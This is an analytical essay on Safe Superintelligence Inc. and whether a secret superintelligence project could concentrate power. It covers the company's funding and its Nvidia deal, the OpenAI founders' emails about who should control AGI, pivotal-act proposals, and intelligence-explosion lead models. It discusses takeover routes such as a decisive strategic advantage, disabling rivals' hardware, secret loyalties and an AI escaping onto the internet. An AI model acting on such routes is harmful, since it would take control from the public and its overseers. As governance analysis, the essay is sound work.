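# Legitimacy and power concentration in a secret project to build superintelligence

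## What is Safe Superintelligence Inc., and why does its plan raise a question of power?

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is a private American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024 with the sole goal of building a safe superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is an AI system about as good as skilled humans at the same range of work. SSI has since raised billions of dollars but has released no product and published no research.

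The company gets much of its attention because of Sutskever's reputation. He was one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current era of AI, and he co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, where he became chief scientist. In November 2023 he joined three other board members in removing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he said he regretted it and asked for Altman's return. Altman got the job back, and Sutskever left in May 2024. SSI launched a month later. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, reported the launch in the context of that dispute and quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety while Altman had not.

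### The founding statement

The fullest official account of Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is still the few short paragraphs it posted on its website in June 2024. The founders described SSI as a "straight-shot" laboratory "with one goal and one product", meaning that it plans to build superintelligence without selling weaker systems along the way. OpenAI and Anthropic sell each generation of their models, partly, they say, so that the public can get used to weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

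The founders wrote that they would "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", but did not explain how they would measure that lead or whether anyone outside the company would check it. They also wrote that their business model left safety, security and progress "all insulated from short-term commercial pressures", but did not say what the business model was. Hetzner pointed out at the time that OpenAI had a structure that capped investors' returns and left control with a nonprofit board, while SSI had not revealed whether it had anything similar. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 how SSI would make money, he replied that the company was concentrating on research and that the answer "will reveal itself". As far as an outsider can tell, SSI is insulated from commercial pressure only by its investors' willingness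 to wait.

The statement contains nothing at all about what SSI would do with a superintelligence once it had one.

### The people and the first investors

Gross left after a year. In a letter to staff and investors dated 3 July 2025 (Safe Superintelligence, *Updates*, 2025), Sutskever announced that he was now formally chief executive, that Levy was president, and that the technical team would continue to report to him. He also mentioned rumours of companies wanting to buy SSI. He later told Patel that Meta had offered to acquire SSI while it was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. "I said no," Sutskever recalled, but Gross "in some sense said yes" and became the only person from SSI to join Meta.

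That refusal is one of the few public examples of how SSI makes a large decision, and Sutskever described it as his own choice. It is unknown whether a director or an investor could have overruled him. Neither the founding statement nor the letter names a board or identifies who holds the voting shares.

The company has very few employees for its valuation. *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* (CTech, July 2026) put the staff at a few dozen, and *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, August 2026) put it at over 50.

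In September 2024, SSI announced a first funding round of $1 billion from the investment firms NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel. A second round in April 2025 raised $2 billion, including $500 million from the investment firm Greenoaks, and increased the company's valuation from $5 billion to $32 billion in about seven months, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence reportedly valued at $32B*. Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia had also invested by then, a source told Reuters for *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025).

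### How the plan softened

When Patel asked in late 2025 whether the straight shot was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of day-to-day competition, but he gave two reasons why SSI might change course. Superintelligence might take a long time to arrive (he forecast 5 to 20 years), and he saw value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people could see it. He argued that seeing an AI do something is "incomparable" to reading an essay about future AI.

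Later in the conversation, Sutskever said this was a change of mind over the past year. He now placed more importance on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance", because he thought people, including most who work on AI, find it hard to imagine systems that do not yet exist. He expected governments and the public to want to do something about powerful AI if they could see it. He said only that the new view "may" work its way back into SSI's plans.

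Sutskever also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. Gradualism would be part of any plan, and the open question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door". This concession is smaller than it sounds, because a company can release a system gradually and still keep every earlier version to itself, so that the first system the public sees is already close to the goal. Sutskever compared that system to "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error after its release. If so, the gradual part could begin after the decisive technical step, and nobody outside the company would have seen the steps before it.

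*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary from the day the interview came out, dates it to 25 November 2025. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a forecast with a useful timeline of the company, mistakenly places it in July 2026, next to the Nvidia deal. Sutskever therefore expressed his doubts eight months before the deal, yet the two companies still introduced SSI in their joint announcement as the world's first straight-shot lab. SSI has not formally withdrawn the original plan or committed itself to the softer one.

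### The Nvidia partnership

SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership on 27 July 2026. In the press release, NVIDIA (2026) promised SSI access to Vera Rubin, its next generation of AI computing systems. The companies expected this and a "substantial investment" to raise SSI's compute (the computing power it has for training and running models) by "an order of magnitude", or roughly tenfold. SSI said in a post quoted by CTech that it would reach ten times its compute within 12 months. Neither company gave the starting figure, so the resulting amount of compute is unknown.

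The release contains one sentence about what Nvidia saw before it invested. The chipmaker entered the partnership "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". The release doesn't describe the research or report any results. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". SiliconANGLE, in *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), attributed to Nvidia the claim that SSI had reached a number of significant research milestones, but the press release has no such passage. The safest reading is that a well-informed company looked at the work and judged it worth a large sum. That is some evidence of promise but weaker evidence about safety, since Nvidia sells the chips and gains from the growth of any laboratory that buys them.

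Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters reported that the equity investment was $5 billion, citing a person briefed on the deal. Two people told her that the partnership had come together within weeks.

Published totals for SSI's funding conflict, mostly over whether they include this money:

- Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion.
- In July 2026 CTech's *Nvidia makes major investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup* had more than $3 billion before the new investment, while the same outlet's other article that week, the one CTech ran on the $5 billion, had around $7 billion before it.
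- SiliconANGLE, also in July, reported more than $7 billion on data from PitchBook, a firm that tracks private companies, and did not make clear whether the new money was in the total.
- Globes gave $7 billion in August, with the same ambiguity.
- FutureSearch gave about $8 billion in November, including $5 billion from Nvidia.

The last figure is the easiest to reconstruct, by adding rounds of $1 billion, $2 billion and $5 billion. To have raised $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, SSI would have needed about $4 billion more between November 2025 and July 2026, and none of these outlets identifies such a round. The best-supported totals are about $3 billion without Nvidia's 2026 investment and about $8 billion with it.

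### The model that did not appear

A few weeks after the deal, SSI seemed close to releasing its first model. Gavin Baker, the founder of the investment firm Atreides Management and an investor in SSI, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the company planned to release it in August 2026. On 26 August, Globes reported, citing Baker, that the model was due by early the following week. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), connected this with a post by Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who claimed to have just received access to the most important model release of the year. Casado did not name the model or its maker. Other posts that week about a breakthrough at an unnamed laboratory were no stronger evidence of an SSI release.

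August ended without a launch, and FutureSearch found that no model had appeared by 25 November. A companion forecast by FutureSearch (2026) recorded that SSI had posted nothing new on its updates page since the Nvidia announcement. News coverage to early December 2026 reports no release either. SSI has not said whether Baker was wrong or whether it changed its plans. FutureSearch cut its estimated chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything in 2026 from 38% in August to 3%, and it gives a 40% chance that the company will show the public nothing before the end of 2028. These are one forecaster's judgements, but the record so far gives little reason to expect more openness soon.

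The public learned of a possible SSI launch date from an investor, and the company never told the public what became of it. Nvidia, by contrast, saw SSI's research before it invested. SSI may have good reasons for being selective, such as preventing the theft of its ideas. Private companies commonly show investors what they hide from rivals, and in most industries few people would care.

### Why this is a question of power

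SSI's plan raises a question of power because of what the company wants to build. "The whole problem is the power," Sutskever told Patel when explaining why advanced AI is hard to deal with. If a system outperformed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, the people who controlled it could gain an advantage in science, business, politics and war at once. Writers on AI governance use "power concentration" to mean a shift of control over society's major decisions to a very small number of people. SSI has about fifty employees, and its technical staff report to one man.

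None of this shows that SSI will build superintelligence, or that it would misuse it if it did. Nobody outside the company and its investors knows how close it is. Most of the arguments about power concentration concern secret or single AI projects in general and do not mention SSI. Applying them to the company is an inference, which may fail if SSI is behind its rivals or more open than it looks.

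Explaining what would be wrong with such a concentration requires two more ideas, legitimacy and accountability. Someone has legitimacy when they have the right to make decisions that bind others, not just the ability. A hijacker can decide where an aeroplane lands but has no right to. Someone is accountable when they must explain their decisions to others who can impose consequences, as a minister must to a parliament that can vote the government out.

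Having the right to make a decision is different from being accountable for it. A judge with a lifetime appointment may have every right to rule on a case but answer to almost nobody for the ruling. SSI's position could be closer to the reverse. Its leaders presumably answer in some measure to the investors who have put in billions, on unpublished terms, but that alone would not give anyone the right to decide how a superintelligence affects people who never invested. If SSI's plan works, who decides what happens with the result, and who outside the company can hold those people accountable?

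## What is the single-project scenario, and does SSI repeat it?

In the single-project scenario, one AI project gets so far ahead of the others that its leaders can act without anyone else's consent. The idea is at least a decade older than SSI. Its best-known source is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked whether one project might get far enough ahead to shape the future by itself.

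### From a lead to control

The scenario starts with several groups building advanced AI and one of them ahead, say by six months. If progress is steady, this lead matters little, because the others reach the same point half a year later. It matters much more if the leader's AI becomes good enough to do AI research and so speeds up its own improvement (an intelligence explosion). If research in the leading laboratory then runs ten times as fast, the leader makes five years' worth of progress at the old rate in six months, and its rivals get none of the speed-up until they have a similar system. Bostrom's general point was that the outcome depends on how long the rapid progress lasts compared with the gap between the competitors.

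The lead may then grow into what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including states. To have one, a company would need something like the ability to break into any computer system, or to design weapons that no army could counter, before anyone could copy its technology or shut it down. Having better software than its competitors wouldn't be enough.

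From that point a few people choose for everyone, even if they choose to do very little. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom suggested it could in theory have used those years to establish lasting dominance. The United States chose not to, but the people who would have lived under that dominance had no vote on the decision.

The scenario could fail at any step. Rivals may catch up, the advantage may not be decisive, or a government may step in. It is also unclear whether a company of SSI's size could get such a lead.

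### Pivotal acts

Some people who worry about AI risk think the first project to build a safe AGI should use its advantage to carry out a "pivotal act", one drastic action that ends the danger from all the other projects. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose usual example was an AI that destroys the specialised chips that everyone else's AI runs on.

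Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, disputed an argument for a pivotal act that he said he had heard from dozens of people. The argument is that AGI could kill everyone unless its makers align it very carefully with human values. If the first group manages this but other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. The first group should therefore use its AI to disable the others' hardware.

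Critch, an AI researcher, accepted both premises, but where the argument has "the group" allowing other projects to continue, he would write "the world". He thought the conclusion didn't follow, because it assumes that the company must do everything itself. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

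He also argued that the intention does harm even if nobody carries it out. A project with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions stop wanting to work with it, and as it grows its staff start to suspect each other of disloyalty. If it gets a powerful system, its people will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. Employees who leave take knowledge of the plan with them. Rivals who learn of it fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks.

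Critch agreed that humanity should have some means of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AI system escaping onto the internet, but he objected to AGI developers planning to build and hold those means themselves. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many smaller acts. He conceded that this takes more coordination but thought it would involve less extreme risk.

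The best reply is that everyone else will probably fail. One commenter on Critch's essay wrote that defenders of pivotal acts have considered governments and regulators and expect them to fail, adding that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." A reader of Critch's follow-up suggested that perhaps nobody on either side could yet name a strategy made up entirely of politically acceptable steps. So the crux is the largely empirical question of whether institutions would act in time if someone showed them convincing evidence.

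SSI has never said whether it would use a superintelligence against rival projects, and nothing public suggests that it plans to. Critch wrote two years before SSI existed, so applying his argument to the company is an inference. His alternative requires early demonstrations to neutral outsiders, and Nvidia was not neutral when it saw SSI's research because it was about to invest. Sutskever's more recent interest in letting the public see powerful AI early is closer to what Critch proposes.

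### The OpenAI emails

Fear of a single dominant project helped create OpenAI, where Sutskever worked for more than eight years. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company has made many of the founders' emails public, including an unusually frank discussion of who should control AGI.

On 25 May 2015 Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message is in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a newsletter edition that reprints court exhibits. Altman thought AI development almost certainly couldn't be stopped and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He wanted a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world.

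A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for governing it. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide", meaning Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. The email also described the mission as "individual empowerment" and a "distributed version of the future", so Altman evidently saw no conflict between spreading AI widely and letting five rich men decide the unclear cases. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

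By November the proposal had changed from the five to a board of Musk, Altman and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. This was a stronger check than the June version, but the founders would still have chosen who oversaw them.

In January 2016, Sutskever told his OpenAI co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could use their published work to build something unsafe. He wrote that everyone should share in the benefits, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". SSI's silence about its research is consistent with that view.

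In 2017 OpenAI's founders realised they would need billions of dollars and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. In July Sutskever wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that OpenAI had to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", among other things. Musk then demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024), which published the correspondence while defending itself against him.

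Musk's own email about the board is less stark. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With 16 members, he wanted about a quarter of the influence.

A week later, on 20 September, Sutskever sent a reply that he and Brockman had signed. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, and wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if ...".

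The argument depends on those last four words. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, and Brockman and Sutskever didn't accuse him of lying. They thought his intentions might change once the company made real progress, and that nothing in the structure would then stop him.

They also rejected his assurance that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered that once a company is on track to AGI, it matters far more than any individual in it. If they were right, resignation is a weak check at the stage when people most need one. They also admitted that they hadn't seriously considered what would follow if they succeeded, because the subject had seemed "so hubristic".

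Musk replied the same day, "Guys, I've had enough." He left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI had an interest in choosing emails that embarrass him, but the passage about a dictator is identical in the court exhibit, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces.

People who objected to one person or company controlling AGI have gone on to found labs that raise the same concern. Musk and Altman set up OpenAI so that Google wouldn't control AGI. Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and within two years his co-founders were making much the same complaint about him. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. Sutskever left the organisation he had tried to protect from one-man control and started another, in which the technical team reports to him. SSI is an imperfect example, because its founders' stated concerns were safety and commercial pressure, not anyone seeking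 a monopoly. The 2017 test, whether the person at the top could take control if he chose to, still applies to SSI, but nobody outside the company can say what the answer is.

Sutskever seems to have become more pessimistic since then. Testifying in Musk's lawsuit in 2025, he said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saintly person to end up in that position. He compared the choice to one between politicians, though the public doesn't get to vote on who controls AGI.

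His former colleagues Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 30 November 2026). Such an agreement would bind several companies, whereas the 2015 plan relied on the good judgement of one founding group.

### One project or several?

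Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether having more projects would reduce the danger of one dominant project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote it and called it a rough research note, compare a future in which all Western AGI work merges into one project, closely tied to the US government, with a future in which several projects compete.

They expected a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could slow the companies down without a merger, and competition improves safety in some ways, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on China was harder to judge. Pooling all Western computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause at the most dangerous stage, but it could also prompt China to pool its own.

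The effect on security was just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it would attract more serious attacks, possibly earlier. Hadshar and Davidson thought that a single project might keep weaker thieves from stealing the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) without stopping China.

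They were much clearer about power. A merged project would hold more resources than any competitor does now and would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to use worse ones. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would be easier to build a secret loyalty into the AI, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The government could impose checks and balances, but dropping a policy is easier than ending competition, and the authors had seen no design for such checks that would clearly hold once the project became very powerful.

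Their verdict was that centralisation is "probably net bad", because of the risk of power concentration. They also wrote that anyone very confident of the opposite shouldn't be, and they listed ways in which they could be wrong themselves:

- Only a single project might be able to achieve good enough security.
- Regulation might fail to restrain several competing projects.
- China might not speed up as much as they expect.
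- Someone might design a single project with checks that really work.
- AI takeover, or the spread of world-ending technologies, might be a bigger danger than power concentration.

Much depends on the risk of doom from misaligned AI. Hadshar and Davidson put it below 10%, which they said was lower than many people's estimates. A reader who puts it at 50% could accept the rest of their reasoning and still prefer one careful project. They also thought that how well the work is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

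They didn't think a decisive strategic advantage was inevitable, even if AI starts to automate AI research. They believed that government measures, done well, could make the risk very small. Governments could oversee how the leading project trains and uses its systems. They could also require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. SSI doesn't sell access to anything, so applying these measures to it would take a law that covers companies with no customers.

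Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher whom Hadshar and Davidson thank for comments on their note, has argued against centralisation on moral grounds. He compared a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which tempts and corrupts even well-meaning owners. He argued that a project that gathers enough power to take over the world wrongs everyone else, whatever its intentions, because it leaves them at its mercy. By contrast, he considered it legitimate to gain influence by winning people over to your values or by earning money selling them things.

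Cotton-Barratt's explanation of why power corrupts is the part of his essay most relevant to SSI. He argues that most people behave decently largely because they depend on others with roughly equal power, and that great power insulates its holder from that influence. SSI says it is insulated from "short-term commercial pressures", which can make a laboratory less careful. But a company that needs no customers also has one less group whose wishes it must consider. Cotton-Barratt described his essay as deliberately one-sided and allowed that centralisation might still be the best option.

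These writers had in mind a project that wins the race or that a government makes the only one, whereas SSI is one of many competitors. FutureSearch describes it as perhaps the purest of the "neolabs", a wave of AI startups that have raised billion-dollar sums. Its existence makes the field less concentrated. But Hadshar and Davidson valued competitors for doing things such as selling AI to the public, publishing safety research and exposing each other's failures. SSI has so far done none of these in public, so it has added few of the benefits of competition.

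### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe another reason to worry about the number of projects, a purely statistical one. When several well-meaning groups can each take a step that affects everyone, the group most optimistic about the step decides whether it happens, even if all the others judge it correctly.

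Suppose that ten groups could each launch a powerful AI system, that a launch would in fact be a disaster, and that each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If the groups judge independently, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one launches is what remains:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If ten careful groups are each right 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them is wrong. With twenty groups, the chance is 64%. Ten groups would each have to cut their error rate to about 0.5% to bring the total risk down to 5%. Real laboratories share methods and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes overlap and the true risk would be lower. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, it would be only 5%.

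This counts against having many projects, since each new one adds another chance of a mistake. An eleventh group with the same 5% error rate would raise the total risk from 40% to 43%. If SSI were that group and had a fifth of the others' error rate, it would still add about half a percentage point. SSI could lower the total risk only by making the other groups more careful or by stopping them, and it has published no safety methods for them to copy.

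The same calculation is also an argument against acting alone. If the ten groups agree that none will launch unless at least one other has independently judged the launch safe, the chance of a disaster drops from 40% to about 9%, even though their error rates stay the same. Most of the danger therefore came from letting each group act on its own judgement. SSI has announced no arrangement that would require anyone outside the company to agree before it released a superintelligence.

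Merging everything into one project would also cut the figure, to 5%. But the calculation assumes that every group wants to avoid a disaster and that the groups differ only in judgement. It leaves out the possibility that a group launches a working system for its own ends, which is what Brockman and Sutskever worried about in 2017.

### Critics who name SSI

Few of SSI's critics have made the argument about power. The most direct attack on the company's launch was TechRadar's *OpenAI co-founder's new company promises 'Safe Superintelligence'*, whose headline called the goal "a laughably impossible dream". The writer suspected that SSI cared more about superintelligence than about safety. If superintelligence is impossible, SSI may waste its investors' money, but it won't gain the power that superintelligence would bring.

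Others complain that SSI has nothing to show. Globes reported in August 2026 that some of its investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. Such pressure would work against the founders' 2024 promise to avoid "management overhead or product cycles" so that they could "scale in peace" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

Some commenters on AI-risk forums are harsher. One expected SSI to release something "neither superintelligent nor safe". Another thought Sutskever no better than the heads of the other AI companies, because trying to build superintelligence is wrong whoever does it. Both commenters are anonymous and offer little argument, and the second objection applies equally to SSI's larger rivals. No prominent critic appears to have accused SSI by name of heading for the kind of control that Bostrom described.

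### How closely SSI fits

SSI resembles the single-project scenario in how it is organised. There is no public evidence that it resembles it in strength.

| In the scenario | At SSI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One project is far ahead of all others | It has released no model, so nobody can rank it | Unknown |
| The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage | Nothing public suggests this | None so far |
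| A few people control the project | About fifty staff, with the technical team reporting to Sutskever; board and voting rights unpublished | Probably close |
| Nobody else has to consent | It has announced no outside approval for a launch | Close, as far as anyone can tell |
| The project keeps its best systems to itself | It sells nothing, though its rivals sell theirs | Close for SSI, not for the industry |
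| The leaders use their AI to stop rivals | It has not said what it would do | Unknown |
| Government and project merge | It is a private company with no announced merger | None |

If SSI ever had a lead, outsiders would find it hard to see. FutureSearch thinks SSI is highly unlikely to offer a system that outsiders can test and rank. FutureSearch expects the first sign that SSI has caught up with the leading laboratories to come from press reports, backed by an independent expert's assessment of an internal model. By then SSI could have been using the model for months.

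## Could a small company get far enough ahead to act alone?

A small company could get far enough ahead to act alone, but only if several uncertain conditions all held, and published opinion on balance considers it unlikely. The worry about SSI's power depends on this factual question, because if a small company can't get far ahead of its rivals and stay there, who runs it matters about as much as who runs any other technology company.

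### How a small lead grows

The usual argument starts with an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what would follow if AI took over scientific research, estimates the growth of "AI research effort", the useful research thinking done by all running AI systems combined. On the trends of early 2025, it was growing at least 25-fold a year, from about a tenfold gain in model efficiency multiplied by a 2.5-fold increase in chips to run the models on. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. AI's growth has little effect on the world's total research effort while AI does only a small share of it, but once AI does as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's own rate.

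Much of that growth depends on ever more chips and electricity, which SSI would struggle to buy on the scale of its largest rivals. But the same paper describes a loop that needs no new hardware, in which AI systems improve the software that AI runs on and the improved systems find further improvements. This looks like the most feasible route for a small company.

The loop could easily die out. The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, must have saved some time for the engineers who designed the next copier, but it didn't lead to runaway progress in photocopiers. In AI, the first automated researchers might double the performance of the next generation, which might improve the one after it only 1.5-fold, with gains continuing to shrink. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance, many times in a row. Past data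 on software efficiency suggest a roughly even chance of this, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

The faster everyone moves, the more a given lead is worth. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one company stays exactly three months ahead of a rival on the same path. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is 2 times ahead. If capability doubles every month, those three months contain three doublings, and the leader is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times ahead. In general:

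size of lead = 2^(months ahead ÷ months per doubling)

The leader's head start is the same in both cases, and only the pace has changed.

Doubling every month, however, would mean growing about 4,000-fold in a year. At 25-fold growth a year, one doubling takes about 2.6 months, and a three-month lead is worth a factor of about 2.2. The paper's rapid scenario, which includes a successful software loop, averages about 40-fold growth a year over a decade, which would make the same lead worth a factor of 2.5. According to the paper, most of a decade's growth could come in one short burst, and a small company with a lead of a few months would probably need such a burst. It is also unclear what an eightfold lead would let a company do, because nobody knows how many doublings separate a better product from the ability to overpower a state.

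So far the growth rate has been constant. If the growth rate itself keeps rising (super-exponential growth), the gap widens without the leader doing anything special. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has a toy example with two economies on the same curve, one of them a single unit of time further along. If an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²), the leader's advantage is:

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

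Even if the follower makes no mistakes, the leader is about 20 times larger at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the same leader would stay about 2.7 times larger.

All of this works against SSI if it starts behind. A company that is three months late to a period of monthly doubling has an eighth of the leader's capability, and it can catch up only by growing faster. In another invented example, the rivals are eight times ahead and double their capability every three months, while a new method lets SSI double every month. SSI draws level after four and a half months and is eight times ahead after nine. This assumes that the rivals neither copy the method nor speed up during those nine months, which is a strong assumption.

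### From a research lead to lasting power

A lead in AI research isn't yet control over anything else. The company has to convert it before the others catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests several ways of doing so:

- buying exclusive rights to minerals or power-generation sites before other people see their value
- filing patents on an unprecedented scale
- building huge solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear
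- using temporary influence to shape regulation in its own favour
- building an automated military from scratch.

Resources in space could matter most in the long run. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever got to the rest first could grow far more powerful than everyone else without attacking anyone.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note, goes further and considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. With superintelligence, such a project might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The note describes this as speculative. How likely it is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can manage without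 relying on outsiders.

That last condition is hard for a small company to meet. An intelligence explosion could perhaps happen inside rented data centres, but mines, power stations and drone factories need suppliers, permits and, at least until robots replace them, many workers. Such projects are also hard to hide, because patent offices publish applications and people would notice a solar farm the size of a city. A company could keep a research lead secret for a while, but most ways of making the lead permanent would reveal it, so the company would have to be strong enough to withstand opposition before it started. Hacking and persuasion are exceptions, because a company could do both at scale with little more than computers.

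### The case that SSI could do it

The case for SSI depends on it having a method that nobody else has. Sutskever told Patel that the company differs from others mainly in its technical approach. He wouldn't describe it in detail, but it concerns generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He thinks AI models are dramatically worse at this than people. He expected the methods that other companies were using in 2025 to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought the industry had "more companies than ideas". If he is right, his rivals will gain less from their much larger budgets than they hope.

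In an unconfirmed account of the method in August 2026, Globes reported that AI experts thought SSI had found a way for a model to change its own weights as it reads, so that it keeps what it learns. Today's models lose new information when a conversation ends. According to Globes, models that keep what they learn would be more efficient and would reduce the advantage of scale. But the account came with news of an imminent launch that never took place, so it deserves little weight.

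Sutskever also argued that research needs less computing power than the largest companies buy. He pointed out that AlexNet was trained on two GPUs, the graphics chips used for AI. No single experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs. He guessed that would be about two of today's. The companies that raise far more money than SSI use much of their computing power to run models for customers, and they need salespeople, as well as engineers and researchers to work on product features. He said that once all that is subtracted, the difference between what they and SSI have left for research becomes "a lot smaller".

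Patel made the good point that public estimates had companies like OpenAI spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Those estimates exclude the cost of serving customers, so they already allow for Sutskever's point about products. SSI had raised $3 billion in total by then. Spread evenly over three years, that would have been $1 billion a year for everything, including salaries, or about a fifth of the lower estimate for OpenAI's experiments.

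Sutskever replied that it depends on how the money is spent. The larger companies divide their compute among many lines of work, while SSI can concentrate its own. This is a fair point, but concentrating helps only if SSI has picked the right idea. He also conceded that more compute helps to build "the absolutely best system", particularly when everyone uses the same approach.

So a small company may discover a new method cheaply but lack the money to exploit it fully. SSI's decision to expand its compute tenfold with Nvidia's help is consistent with this. The $5 billion that Nvidia reportedly invested would cover only about a year of OpenAI's experiments, based on the 2025 estimate of their cost.

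Automating research could make this problem worse. When people do the research, a few dozen exceptional ones can sometimes beat a much larger organisation. When AI does it, the size of a company's research workforce depends mostly on how many chips it has. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that better thinking can be worth more than a great many extra thinkers. Its example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands who voted on moves that four world-class players suggested. Sutskever made a related point when Patel asked what a company would gain from running copies of him. He expected diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently rather than the same". SSI might not need as many copies as its rivals if its system were much better at research than theirs.

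### Why rivals would probably keep up

Sutskever told Patel that the most likely outcome is "multiple such AIs being created roughly at the same time". He has some reason to sound unthreatening, but his investors would presumably like to hear that SSI will build superintelligence alone.

He thought that when one company releases a new kind of AI, the others won't know how it works, but they will know that "something different is possible" and try to work it out. He said this has happened before in AI, when one company made an advance, others scrambled to produce something similar, and competition pushed prices down.

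Sutskever expected the competition to lead to specialisation. One company's AI would be much better at some complicated area of the economy, another's at a different area, and a third's at litigation. Each company would have used so much compute and gained so much experience in its speciality that the others wouldn't want to learn it from scratch. Patel objected that this requires several companies to reach the new kind of AI at about the same time. A company that got there first could put a copy of its system into every job in the economy and combine what the copies learned.

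Sutskever called that "a valid argument" but said his "strong intuition" was that things wouldn't go that way. Patel's argument was stronger. If companies are reluctant to learn what another company has already mastered, that reluctance protects whoever is first, so a company that was first in every field would have nothing to fear from specialists.

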